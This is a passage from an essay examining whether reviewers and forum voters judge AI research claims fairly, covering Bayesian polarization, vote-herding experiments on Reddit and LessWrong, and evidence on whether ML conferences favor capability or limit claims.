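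Jern and colleagues then give a possible explanation of the death penalty experiment. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the penalty deters murder but thinks most experts disagree, and that studies find the truth 90% of the time when the experts are right but only 50% of the time when they are wrong. Two conflicting studies are then evidence that the experts are wrong, which favors the supporter's view. On these figures, the supporter's confidence that the penalty deters murder should rise from 80% to 88%, and that of an opponent with the opposite beliefs should fall from 20% to 12%. Nobody knows whether the students reasoned like this, and Jern and colleagues only say that the experiment cannot exclude it.

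They also tested whether people can reason this way, by asking 417 people online to diagnose a patient from two conflicting test results. In one version, a consistent reasoner should have become more certain of the original diagnosis. When participants first had to choose which test was right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control version. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. Participants' priors affected their judgments in roughly the right direction, but many participants did not follow Bayes' rule. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, a theoretical paper, concludes that ideally rational people can polarize even with endless shared evidence.

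AI researchers could easily disagree about which way flawed tests of AI models err. An enthusiast may think they usually understate what a model can do, because a careless prompt or too little time makes a capable model fail. If 90% of flawed studies report a limit, the multiplier in the example falls from 5.7 to 3.6. A skeptic may reply that flawed tests usually overstate what a model can do, because the answers have leaked into the training data. Either view would justify giving some papers less weight. Researchers can check both views, unlike a general feeling of distrust, by rerunning the tests with better prompts or new questions.

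A reader who becomes more confident whatever the result has no such justification. Jern and colleagues call this inevitable belief reinforcement, and give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. In the worked example, the enthusiast can move up to 0.59 after a limit report only because a capability report would have moved them down to 0.04. A skeptic might instead take every failure as proof that models cannot reason and every success as proof that they memorize. Memorization might be a good reason to ignore the successes, but it cannot turn them into further evidence that models cannot reason. An observer can detect this pattern only by seeing how the same person reacts to opposite results, which a single forum comment doesn't show.

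### Finding errors only in unwelcome papers

Reviewers who find errors mostly in papers they dislike may be biased, but the extra checking can also be sensible. Kelly illustrates this with two versions of a story about Cebes, a character in Plato who hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. In the first, Cebes reasons that the argument must contain a flaw because its conclusion is false. In the second, the same suspicion makes him check the argument more closely, and he finds a word that changes meaning halfway through. That flaw counts against the argument for everyone, including people who believe the soul is immortal.

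Kelly treats how hard to look for flaws in a study as a practical question, like whether there is time to finish an argument before catching a flight. Scientists spend more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it. In the worked example, the enthusiast thinks a limit paper has a 52% chance of being flawed and a capability paper only 21%, so an hour of checking is more likely to find a flaw in the limit paper.

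Readers become biased if they forget how hard they checked each paper. Suppose the enthusiast would catch 70% of flawed limit papers but only 25% of flawed capability papers, and finds no flaw in one paper of each kind. The limit paper has passed a much harder test, so its chance of being sound should rise from 48% to 76%, while the capability paper's should rise only from 79% to 83%. A reader who still feels the original 31-point difference is ignoring what their own checking showed. Kelly similarly concludes that people who know they check unwelcome evidence harder should be less confident in long-held opinions that have benefited from this habit.

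Mahoney's reviewers were therefore not necessarily irrational to catch the typing error far more often when the results were unwelcome. Reviewers who saw no results caught it only a little more often than those who saw welcome ones, which suggests that unwelcome results increased scrutiny more than welcome results reduced it. However, the no-results group had fewer chances to notice the error, so neutral readers of the full paper may have caught it more often than that group did.

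The defense works better for a reader with limited time than for a referee. A referee can check in a few seconds whether eight children can form groups of three, and the editor needs to know the answer whatever the experiment found.

### Rating the same method differently

A surprising result may be evidence of a problem the reader cannot see, such as a bug, made-up data or a finding picked from twenty attempts, but it doesn't affect whether the design described in the paper suits the question. So if a paper describes its method fully and readers rate that method lower when they dislike the result, Bayesian reasoning doesn't justify the lower rating.

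Mahoney's reviewers look biased by this standard. Among those who saw clear results, ratings of the method correlated at 0.94 with the final recommendation, where 1 would be a perfect match. Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which an overall impression of the paper affects the rating of every part. The reviewers might reply that no description is complete and that they were also judging how well the researchers had carried out the experiment, but a halo effect seems more likely than a careful inference about hidden problems in a puzzle experiment.

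In the same data, reviewers marked the paper down in their recommendations for unwelcome results but hardly up for welcome ones. This pattern is easier to defend and need not be a sign of hostility, because the worked example also has a larger drop than rise. A paper that starts at 70% rises by only 9 points for a reader who expected its result and falls by 22 for a reader who didn't.

People sometimes dislike a conclusion for reasons unrelated to how likely it is to be true. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) gave 101 people six invented research reports, three with neutral conclusions and three with morally offensive ones. Participants agreed less that the offensive studies were well conducted (3.36 against 3.76 on a five-point scale). Paying people for accuracy made no difference in a further experiment. Colombo and colleagues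 conclude that moral offense biases judgment even after accounting for how credible the claims were.

The comparison in the first experiment is weaker than that. In a separate test, 40 students rated the credibility of the three neutral claims at 2.4 out of 5 on average, and the offensive ones at 1.65. Most of the difference came from one neutral claim, that eating breakfast helps people keep a healthy weight. Part of the gap in the experiment's ratings may therefore come from reasonable doubt about unlikely claims.

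The consequences of a mistake can still justify caution about acting on a study's claim, but they don't justify calling the study badly designed. MacCoun explains that people may demand more proof before they act on a claim if wrongly accepting it would be worse than wrongly rejecting it. If it would be nine times worse, they should act only when the probability that the claim is true is above 0.9. A safety team could reasonably set that threshold before relying on a claim that a model cannot help make a weapon.

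### Astrology, telepathy and very strong priors

The psychologists who rated astrology research lower when its results supported astrology have a good defense. Suppose one of them thinks astrology has a 1% chance of being true and otherwise shares the assumptions of the worked example. After reading that astrology worked, they should think the study is only 4% likely to be sound. The psychologists saw only a short abstract, so the study could easily have had flaws they couldn't see. But they should also raise their belief in astrology from 1% to about 5%, and we can't tell from a low quality rating alone whether anyone did.

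Someone with a strong enough prior can use it to excuse almost any rating. Williams, who thinks the evidence supports telepathy, collects examples from the dispute over it in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?* (2015). In 1951, the psychologist Donald Hebb admitted that the evidence for ESP would have convinced scientists on almost any other subject, and called his own rejection of it "in the literal sense" prejudice. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz reportedly said that not even his own senses could make him believe in telepathy. Hebb's position is compatible with Bayes' rule because he allowed that he might be wrong, but Helmholtz's amounts to a prior of zero, which no evidence can change.

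Enough evidence can overcome any prior probability above zero. If each paper multiplies the odds by 5.7, eight independent papers would raise a one-in-a-million claim to about even odds. Skeptics of telepathy can resist this only by arguing that the papers are not independent, for example because they share a faulty procedure or because failed experiments stay unpublished. *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) makes a similar argument by treating parapsychology as a control group for science, since its effects presumably don't exist but its researchers find them about as easily as other scientists find theirs. Anyone who accepts this argument should also lower their trust in ordinary studies that meet the same standards, including those whose conclusions they like.

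Williams's main complaint is that the skeptics kept changing their standards. In 1986, the skeptic Ray Hyman and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton agreed on stricter rules for ganzfeld experiments. A later analysis of studies that followed the rules found that people picked the right image 32% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Hyman then objected to inferring a new phenomenon from statistics alone. Other analysts found no significant effect in a later set of studies, so Hyman had other reasons for doubt. Still, an objection that would have applied before the experiments is much more convincing if the critic raises it then.

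Reviewers can rarely justify priors about AI as extreme as their priors about astrology. Centuries of physics and biology count against astrology, but no comparable evidence settles whether next year's models will be able to do a given task. A reviewer who is 99% sure either way needs to explain what that confidence is based on.

### Passing the doubt to someone else

Even a reviewer who reasons correctly can cause someone else to count the prior twice. Suppose an area chair shares the enthusiast's prior of 0.2, and a reviewer with the same prior reports a 0.48 probability that the limit paper is sound. If the chair treats that figure as an assessment of the method alone and then adds their own doubts about the conclusion, they arrive at 0.42, as the enthusiast did.

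The problem gets worse with more reviewers. If three of them each report 48% and the chair treats each report as independent evidence of a weakness, the chair will put the paper's chance of being sound at 13%. The chair's belief in the limit then rises only from 20% to 25%, even though every reviewer applied Bayes' rule correctly and none found a flaw. These figures are a worked example, not conference data, but the same thing could happen on a forum if readers take a low karma score as independent evidence against an argument they already doubted.

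## How far do votes on online forums follow quality?

Voters on a forum can usually see an argument's current score before they vote, so their votes are only partly independent evidence that it is worth reading. If forty-nine of fifty people voted for an argument only because the first person did, their fifty votes would be little more evidence than one. Researchers have measured how much seeing the score matters by casting votes at random, and by comparing scores with the opinions of people who couldn't see them. Most of this evidence comes from Reddit and similar general-interest sites, and only one small experiment took place on an AI safety forum.

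### A random first vote

Comments that do well early also tend to do well later, but this may be because they are good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, avoided this problem by casting the first vote on some comments themselves. They ran the experiment from December 2010 to May 2011 on an unnamed news site that worked much like Reddit, randomly dividing 101,281 new comments into three groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments immediately got an artificial upvote, 1,942 got a downvote and 95,290 got neither. Users who didn't know about the experiment then cast 308,515 votes on the comments.

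An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. The average score on the site was only 1.9, so the gain was about half a point. But Aral reports in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that the upvote also made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10.

The artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They made viewers more likely to vote the comment down, but even more likely to vote it up, apparently to correct a score they thought was unfair. Friends of the comment's author were especially quick to help. Viewers did not similarly correct the false upvotes. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence at Microsoft Research, told MIT News that this difference would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive. If so, users of a more critical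 forum might not correct unfair downvotes as reliably.

An upvote could also raise a score by attracting readers, without changing anyone's opinion. A LessWrong user made this objection under *Social influence bias and the karma system*, a post about the experiment, saying that they read highly rated comments more often because those are less likely to waste their time. The site used in the experiment did not sort comments by popularity, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Taylor reports in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the artificial votes attracted more voters, but apparently not voters of a different kind. The proportion of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so some people probably did change their opinions.

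Following other people's votes can be sensible. Another LessWrong user described reading a post whose math they couldn't fully check. If the first three votes were all positive, they would probably vote for it too, and if all three were negative, they would suspect an error and wouldn't. Someone replied that voters are supposed to provide information, not consume it. Both are right, because considering the other votes gives the first user a more accurate opinion of the post, but a vote based on them adds little information to the score. Later readers who treat that vote as a separate judgment count the first three votes twice.

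### Does herding happen on technical subjects?

Muchnik and colleagues found that artificial upvotes attracted further upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society. They found no such herding in economics, information technology (IT), general news or the section for fun. This is weak evidence that people judge technical arguments independently of earlier votes, because only 4,049 upvoted comments were divided among all these subjects, and a half-point effect is easy to miss in a small group. Finding an effect in politics and none in IT also does not establish that the two differ, which would require comparing them directly.

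Even if the difference is real, it is hard to know which subjects an AI safety forum most resembles. The economist Matthew Jackson asked in MIT News whether herding depends on how subjective or emotional a subject is. A comment about fixing a software bug is neither, and other users can check whether the fix works. A forecast that AI agents will soon run factories uses technical evidence, but it is closer to politics in that nobody can check it yet and people care about the answer.

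In *LW anchoring experiment*, the pseudonymous writer gwern describes a randomized test on LessWrong in 2012. When gwern or another participating author published a post, a coin toss decided whether its first comment would begin with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted". They wrote the comment from a second account, without voting on the post, and gave a generic reason, such as that the post was very interesting or not very interesting. A month later, the eight posts with praise averaged 44 karma and the nine with criticism averaged 21.

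This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Without one very popular post, the average for the praised posts falls to 33 and the p-value rises to 0.20. The result is compatible with no effect, but 17 posts are too few to rule out a large one. Readers also voted the planted empty criticism down to about −6 on average, while they left the equally empty praise near zero.

### How a small lead grows

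Because a post's karma affects its position on the page, an early lead can grow even if nobody changes their opinion of the post. When the first few people to see a new post give it a vote or two, it rises above other posts of the same age, so more people see it. Some of them vote for it, which keeps it near the top, where still more people see it.

Suppose two equally good posts appear at the same time, and a tenth of the people who see either one vote for it. Post A gets one lucky vote and takes the top position, which 200 people see each hour, while 100 see post B below it. A gains 20 votes an hour and B gains 10, so after three hours A has 61 and B has 30. If B is better and 15% of the people who see it vote for it, it has 45 votes after three hours and is still falling behind. To catch up, B needs votes from more than 20% of the people who see it, which is more than twice A's rate.

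Social influence makes it harder for B to catch up to A. If A's higher score makes people 32% more likely to vote for it, A gains about 26 votes an hour, and B needs votes from more than 26% of the people who see it. Ranking newer posts higher doesn't help B, because both posts are the same age.

Gwern tested the start of this process on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers (*Hacker News submission analysis*). New links there first appear on a page that few users visit, and move to the front page if they get votes. In 2014, gwern repeatedly took the five newest links and randomly decided whether to vote for each, for 293 links in all. About 27% of the links gwern voted for later scored above 10, which gwern took as a sign that they had reached the front page, compared with about 15% of the others.

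The vote therefore roughly doubled the odds of success, although the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 16% increase to nearly a fourfold increase. Gwern also added more links after an initial analysis gave a weaker result than hoped, which makes a chance finding more likely. The experiment still suggests that a technical audience doesn't prevent this problem, which can arise simply because few people look at new links.

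### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a much larger experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program upvoted, downvoted or left alone each of 93,019 new posts and 96,486 comments. It voted either immediately or after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, it recorded the scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes.

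| Experiment | Does score affect position? | Effect of one upvote on the average final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | No | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | Yes | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | Yes, among replies to the same post or comment | No significant effect | −37% |

An extra vote made almost no difference to the typical post, since at least half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less. Most of the gain went to the few posts that became popular. An upvote made a post 8% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 25% more likely to reach 2,000. A downvote did not reduce a post's chance of reaching those scores. If votes work similarly on AI safety forums, early luck matters most for the most widely read posts.

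Downvotes did much more harm to comments, perhaps because Reddit shows only the top 200 by default. In a long discussion, one downvote may hide a comment, and users can't correct an unfair score on a comment they never see. This could explain why false downvotes did lasting damage on Reddit but not on the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied.

However, the results for comments are less reliable than those for posts. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or no vote, so each group should have had 32,000 comments, give or take a few hundred. But 35,704 got an upvote and only 28,952 got no vote. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so something else must have affected which comments ended up in each group, and it may have affected their scores too. The groups of posts were nearly equal.

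### Can voters correct an early mistake?

An inferior post that gets an early lead won't always keep it. Van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that groups usually correct such mistakes, because some people choose the better option even when it is unpopular, which makes it easier for others to do the same.

In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose option A over option B if they decided alone, but by chance 95% of the first people choose A. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and to A's popularity, 55% of them will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. This is still a majority, but it lowers A's overall share, so the next people are less likely to choose A, and its share keeps falling toward 15%.

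Van de Rijt found signs of this correction in six earlier experiments. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer 37% of the time after everyone before them had given it. When just one earlier person gave the right answer, the rate fell to 9%. Van de Rijt then ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually won in every trial.

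This is good evidence that people don't follow a crowd indefinitely, but forums differ from these experiments in two ways. Van de Rijt's argument applies when the unpopular option is as easy to find as the popular one, but sorting a forum by score makes the unpopular one harder to find. Correction also takes time. If A's 95% share comes from the first 20 people, B needs roughly 85 more choices to catch up. Few forum posts get that many votes, and readers may have moved on by then.

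### Comparing scores with independent opinions

The voting experiments show that luck affects scores, but they don't measure how well scores still reflect what people like. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) studied this with an online game in which players saw pairs of Reddit images without their scores and chose the one they preferred. The game collected 20,674 choices from 2,660 people about 400 pairs, or about 50 choices per pair. In 68% of the pairs, most players preferred the higher-scoring image. Random scores would have matched the majority in about 50%.

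Large differences in score were much more informative. When an image from the top 5% of its forum appeared beside one from the bottom half, the majority preferred the higher-scoring image almost 90% of the time. Within the top quarter, differences in score meant little. Glenski and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who let people download songs in several separate online markets that showed how often each song had already been downloaded. The best songs rarely ended up at the bottom and the worst rarely stayed at the top, but the order of the others was unpredictable.

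The 68% figure probably understates how well Reddit's votes follow quality. Many of the pairs had similar scores, and players often disagreed about which image was better. If 50 players split 26 to 24, chance largely decides which image wins, so even a perfect voting system would often fail to match the majority. The scores matched the majority in about 60% of the pairs that players disagreed about most and about 75% of those they agreed about most.

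If AI safety forums are similar, a post with 150 karma is probably better liked than one with 5, but the difference between 60 and 45 is very weak evidence that readers prefer one post to the other. This inference is based on pictures, which people can judge in seconds. A long argument about AI takes more effort to judge, so voters might rely more on its current score or its author's reputation. But they might agree more about a clear mistake in an argument than about which picture is nicer.

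### Votes and the voters' beliefs

Hiding every score would stop readers from influencing each other's votes, but not from favoring arguments they already agree with. None of these experiments tested whether voters favor arguments that fit their technical beliefs. The researchers cast their votes without regard to what a post or comment claimed, and the players in GuessTheKarma chose between pictures.

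Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015), in *Talking to the crowd*, instead trained a program to pick the comment with the most karma from groups of ten written close together in the same Reddit discussion. Random guessing would have succeeded 15% to 19% of the time, depending on the forum. Using only a comment's timing and place in the discussion, the program succeeded 22% to 31% of the time. Adding information about the wording and the author improved the results on four of the six forums and made them worse on the other two. Jaech and colleagues did not measure whether each comment agreed with the views common on its forum, so their results can't show whether agreement earns votes.

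Muchnik and colleagues found that friends were quicker to join in with upvotes. If researchers who share a view of AI also tend to be friends, their votes could favor that view even if they would judge an anonymous argument fairly.

Position on the page also makes it hard to measure bias from scores. In the earlier example of a forum with 70 enthusiasts and 30 skeptics, 54% of readers vote for a typical capability post and 46% for an equally good limit post. If 200 people see the capability post in the top position and 100 see the limit post below it, the posts get 108 and 46 votes, a much larger gap than the readers' bias alone would produce. If the limit post gets the top position instead, it wins by 92 to 54. To estimate the bias, a researcher would need many pairs of posts or a record of how many people saw each one.

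### Who posts in the first place?

Votes can only rank what people post, and people are much more likely to post about some experiences than others. In *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners*, Zhu, Yin and Zhang (2025) collected discussions from Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in which researchers reported how AI conferences had reviewed their papers. They compared these reports with official figures for all submissions. Across three language-processing conferences and two years of ICLR, the average acceptance rate was 30.4%. Among researchers who reported a decision online, it was 62.6% on Zhihu and 56.9% on Reddit. On these averages, researchers whose papers were accepted were three to four times as likely to report the result as those whose papers were rejected.

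Accepted authors, whom Zhu and colleagues call survivors, account for only part of the difference. The rejected authors who posted, whom they call complainers, had unusually high scores. At ICLR, the average score complainers reported was higher than the scores of 80% to 99% of all rejected papers, depending on the year and the site. On Reddit, rejected authors at ICLR 2025 reported a slightly higher average score than accepted authors, 6.53 compared with 6.45. Before the decisions came out, authors with borderline scores were especially likely to post, probably because they wanted advice.

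Someone who learned about peer review from these discussions would think that conferences accept most papers and reject many of the best ones. That impression would be wrong even if every author reported honestly. Complaints about how AI safety forums treat skeptics, or how conferences treat enthusiasts, could mislead people in the same way, because authors have more reason to write about a bad reception when their argument was careful than when it was weak. This is an inference, since Zhu and colleagues studied scores and decisions, not opinions about AI.

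Downvotes might also change who keeps posting, but they don't necessarily drive people away. PsyPost's *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit* describes a study that compared karma losses of the same size. A fall from 101 to 99 was more noticeable than a fall from 102 to 100 because it changed the first digit of the user's total. Users with the more noticeable loss were more likely to post again. LessWrong's posting limits may prevent users from reacting this way.

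## Do machine learning conferences favor claims of success or claims of failure?

Machine learning researchers have reasons to exaggerate both success and failure. An author who introduces a new method benefits when it looks good and older methods look bad, so inflated claims of both kinds can appear in the same paper. Nobody appears to have run the first section's two-version experiment on AI papers, so it is unknown whether reviewers prefer claims of success or claims of failure when the work is equally good. The evidence comes instead from conference records, surveys and researchers' criticism of their own field.

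### Old failures presented as current ones

In 2017, the computer scientists Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested programs that answered questions about a passage of text. When they added a distracting sentence to each passage, the best program's score fell from 81 out of 100 to 39. The added sentences did not fool people. By 2019, a newer program scored 69 on the same altered passages. Other researchers still kept citing the 2017 result as if it described the latest AI, including in an award-winning 2020 paper that drew a conclusion about "current deep learning systems".

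In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) collected cases like this from natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language. Underclaiming means describing AI systems as weaker than the evidence shows. Bowman suggested that researchers underclaimed because earlier hype had embarrassed their field and they were overcorrecting.

Part of the problem was the delay between a model's release and its analysis. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analyzed language models at a 2021 NLP conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay was nearly three years, though it was two years at another conference later in 2021. Anyone reviewing the literature would therefore have compared the successes of the newest models with the failures of much older ones.

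This could be very misleading, because newer models can do much better. On a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could usually analyze with the same code, scored 96%. Bowman accepted that careful analysis takes time and that researchers may choose an old model to reproduce earlier results. But developers tend to repeat old successes with each new model and have little reason to repeat old failures. A claim that models can't do something can therefore remain in the literature long after it stops being true, even if no reviewer prefers such claims.

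Other cases involved tests made of questions that a particular model had already got wrong. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher makes a new test from the 50 it missed. The model will score 0% on the new test, although it usually gets such questions right. A careful person could also score 0% on a test made of questions where they disagreed with everyone else. Bowman found papers that cited low scores on such tests as evidence that models lacked some skill, without mentioning how researchers had chosen the questions.

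Bowman also discussed an argument by the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman agreed that the argument works if meaning is the relationship between words and the outside world. But it doesn't predict how well such a system will translate or answer questions, though several later papers cited it as if it did.

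To prevent these mistakes, Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

These examples show that misleading claims about AI's limits got through peer review, including one in a paper that won an award, but not that reviewers preferred such claims. Bowman chose most of the examples to illustrate the problem and didn't count how many papers exaggerated success. The most relevant evidence about reviewers is Bowman's remark that peer review already does a good deal to restrain overclaiming. If reviewers question exaggerated successes but let exaggerated failures pass, they favor claims about AI's limits. However, the remark was one researcher's impression of the field, and Bowman also wrote that hype was still common in research papers.

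### Making the competition look bad

A commenter on Bowman's Alignment Forum draft agreed that the papers were misleading but doubted that their authors were fighting hype. The commenter argued that academics underclaim in many fields, including those without hype. One ordinary reason is that an author's improvement looks larger if the best existing method looks worse.

Some of Bowman's examples fit this explanation. One paper introduced a new method by citing the 2017 failures it was meant to fix. Fighting hype is an unlikely motive for writing that language systems can't do something and then presenting one that can. In another example, a broad review of attacks on AI systems, the writers had probably just repeated an old description without checking whether it was still true.

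The discussion also included a newer example, Delphi, a model that makes moral judgments. The Delphi paper reported that the model was 91% accurate, compared with 52% for OpenAI's GPT-3. But GPT-3 reached about 84% with better instructions and a few examples, which reduced Delphi's lead from 39 points to about 7. The paper's abstract didn't mention this fairer comparison. Bowman replied that an earlier draft had been closer to this explanation, and admitted that the version about hype was a little too charitable.

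The commenter's explanation changes what we can infer about bias from some of the examples. If a paper exaggerates the failures of old models and then presents a new model that succeeds, its main point is a capability claim. A reviewer may accept it because of the success and hardly notice the underclaiming. This explanation works less well for papers that only analyze existing models, since their authors have no rival method to promote, though they may still benefit from finding a dramatic flaw in a famous model.

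Current models have little trouble with the distracting sentences or the pronoun test that Bowman cites. Bender and Koller's argument is still valid under their definition of meaning, but the leading models now learn from images and from feedback on their answers as well as from text, so they no longer fit its premise. This doesn't mean that claims about models' limits from that period were generally wrong, because Bowman was looking for misleading ones.

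Researchers still generalize from one model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in the literature evaluating AI present a finding about a particular model as a finding about AI in general. In a set of 18,565 abstracts, the odds of such a claim rose by about 23% a year, before correction for classification errors. The estimate covers successes as well as failures. But because models keep improving, a general claim based on an old model's failure often becomes false, while one based on its success usually remains true. Overgeneralizing therefore makes AI look weaker on average, even if researchers do it equally for good and bad results.

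### Pressure to report success

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described the opposite problem in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They thought rapid progress had encouraged an attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments". Conferences usually review a paper only once, without lengthy revision. If reviewers reject a paper with impressive numbers and a poor explanation, its authors may submit it elsewhere unchanged, and the next reviewers may miss the flaws. Reviewers may therefore feel they have to accept it.

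Their examples include a paper that reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The program had a low error rate on images like those it had trained on, but dermatologists must handle unpredictable changes in circumstances. In another case, researchers had credited a series of improvements in language modeling to new designs. When others tuned every system's settings equally well, a design that had barely changed since 1997 did best.

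Lipton and Steinhardt also explained how reviewers can discourage authors from reporting failures. Suppose an author tries three ideas and only one helps. An honest paper would report one success and two failures. A paper that combined all three ideas and reported the same improvement would look more inventive, although its author would have done less to find out what works. Lipton and Steinhardt urged reviewers to prefer the honest paper. Like Bowman, they argued from chosen examples, several from their own papers, and they called their account of the causes speculation.

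More recent evidence of this pressure is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims to have the best results so far, reports the share of accepted papers that used "state of the art" or a similar phrase in their abstracts. At NeurIPS the share rose slightly, from 25.0% in 2021 to 27.7% in 2025, and at ICLR it fell from 28.6% to 24.4%. These figures don't include rejected papers, so they can't show whether the phrase helps a paper get accepted. A search for the phrase would also count an abstract that says "state-of-the-art models fail at this task", which is a limit claim.

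In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences make it too hard to correct published mistakes, and propose a separate track for refutations and critiques. In one of their examples, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave a 2022 award to a paper about training accurate models while protecting privacy. Critics later showed that its method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. In another, a researcher found that a new training method had seemed better than the standard one when compared with a badly tuned version of it. The researcher reported this only on Twitter, saying that the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

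In one of their examples, by contrast, an exaggerated claim about AI's limits did very well. A 2024 paper in *Nature* and several conference papers warned that AI models would quickly get worse as they trained on text and images made by earlier models. In these papers' experiments, each new model trained only on the previous model's output. When critics also kept the original human-made data, models hardly got worse.

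Schaeffer and colleagues mostly discuss examples of exaggerated success, but they didn't choose the examples at random, so the proportion is weak evidence of which claims conferences favor. They acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes, and some of them wrote the critiques they describe, including those of the *Nature* paper.

*Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because reviewers reject them, they take time to write up and they attract few citations. It supports these reasons with research on scientific publishing in general and doesn't count unpublished AI experiments. If it is right, published results are strongly skewed towards success. Suppose 20 teams try a technique and it helps only four of them. If all four successful teams publish but only two of the others do, readers will see the technique work in four papers out of six, although it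 worked for only four teams out of 20.

But most of those unpublished failures wouldn't be limit claims. A new technique's failure to improve a model is a dull result, but a finding that the most famous model in the world can't count is striking, and reviewers might welcome it like any other positive result. This may be why Bowman saw too much pessimism in the same literature where others saw too few negative results.

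### Same score, different decision

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026, which they sorted into 219 topics. They found that a paper's topic helped to predict whether it was accepted, even after accounting for its average reviewer score and year (p = 0.005, or 0.018 after allowing for papers that counted under several topics).

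The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure. Over all six years, ICLR accepted 52.6% of papers that scored about 5.0 in the five most successful topics, and 6.6% in the five least successful. But comparing only the extremes exaggerates the gap, and Xu and colleagues call this eightfold ratio a maximum, not a typical effect. Combining the years may exaggerate it further. Scores fell sharply in 2026, so a 5.0 ranked higher that year, and topics with most of their papers in 2026 would look unusually easy to get accepted in.

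Among 2026 papers that scored about 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rates between two topics was 6.2 percentage points. Luck could account for much of this, since the median gap would still be about 4 points if every topic had 100 papers at that score, each with a 30% chance of acceptance. The overall statistical test suggests that luck doesn't explain everything, but the typical difference is much smaller than eightfold.

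Papers on fast-growing topics were accepted more often than papers on established topics that were shrinking or barely growing. In 2026, the average acceptance rate was 32.5% for ten growing topics, such as getting better answers by letting models compute for longer, and 24.6% for ten established ones, such as older kinds of image-recognition network. The two groups had similar median scores, 4.29 and 4.22. In 2025, the acceptance rates differed more (40.5% and 27.5%), but the growing topics also had higher scores.

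Acceptance rates by topic don't show that reviewers favor exciting claims about what AI can do, because a paper's topic doesn't determine what it concludes. One of the growing topics was reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact, and papers on that subject usually start from something models do badly. Papers on AI agents built from language models, which should appeal to people enthusiastic about AI capabilities, had an acceptance rate of 26.1%, below the conference's overall rate of 28.5%. The rate was 34.9% for papers on a basic method for training neural networks, although that topic was hardly growing.

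High acceptance rates may also cause growth. Xu and colleagues picked the growing topics partly by how many papers each attracted in 2026. If researchers moved into topics that had done well at ICLR the year before, the growing topics would have high acceptance rates in 2025 even if reviewers didn't favor fashionable ones.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often titles used any of 139 promotional words. Topics with more promotional titles had almost exactly the same acceptance rates as other topics (a correlation of about 0.01). Because this comparison is between whole topics, a promotional title might still help or hurt a paper compared with others on the same topic.

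Even a gap between equally scored papers doesn't prove that anyone was biased. An area chair may learn something from the written reviews and the authors' reply that the average score leaves out. Reviewers in one field may also give higher scores than those in another for work of the same quality, in which case a good area chair should treat the same score differently in each field. Xu and colleagues accept both possibilities, but they complain that ICLR presents its scores as a single scale without explaining how area chairs should compare them across topics.

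Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, tried to separate bias from better information by examining ICLR papers close to the acceptance threshold from 2019 to 2025. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than papers with one. The gap was 3.4 points when the authors could be identified from a version posted online before the decision, and 0.2 points when they couldn't.

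If area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' papers should later have done better than other authors' papers, among both accepted and rejected submissions. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this in citations and other outcomes. In 27 tests, which also covered authors' countries and gender, they found no reliable sign of a higher standard. They don't treat this as proof of fairness, because area chairs may have used a famous institution as a clue to quality, which anonymous review is meant to prevent.

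Someone could apply the same method to claims about capabilities and limits by sorting papers by conclusion and tracking what happened to them, but the results would be harder to interpret. Researchers might cite the papers they agree with, so citations could reflect the same bias as the reviews. Researchers might also stop citing a paper that correctly identified a limit once a new model overcomes it, which would make a good paper look like a poor one.

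### Detecting a small bias

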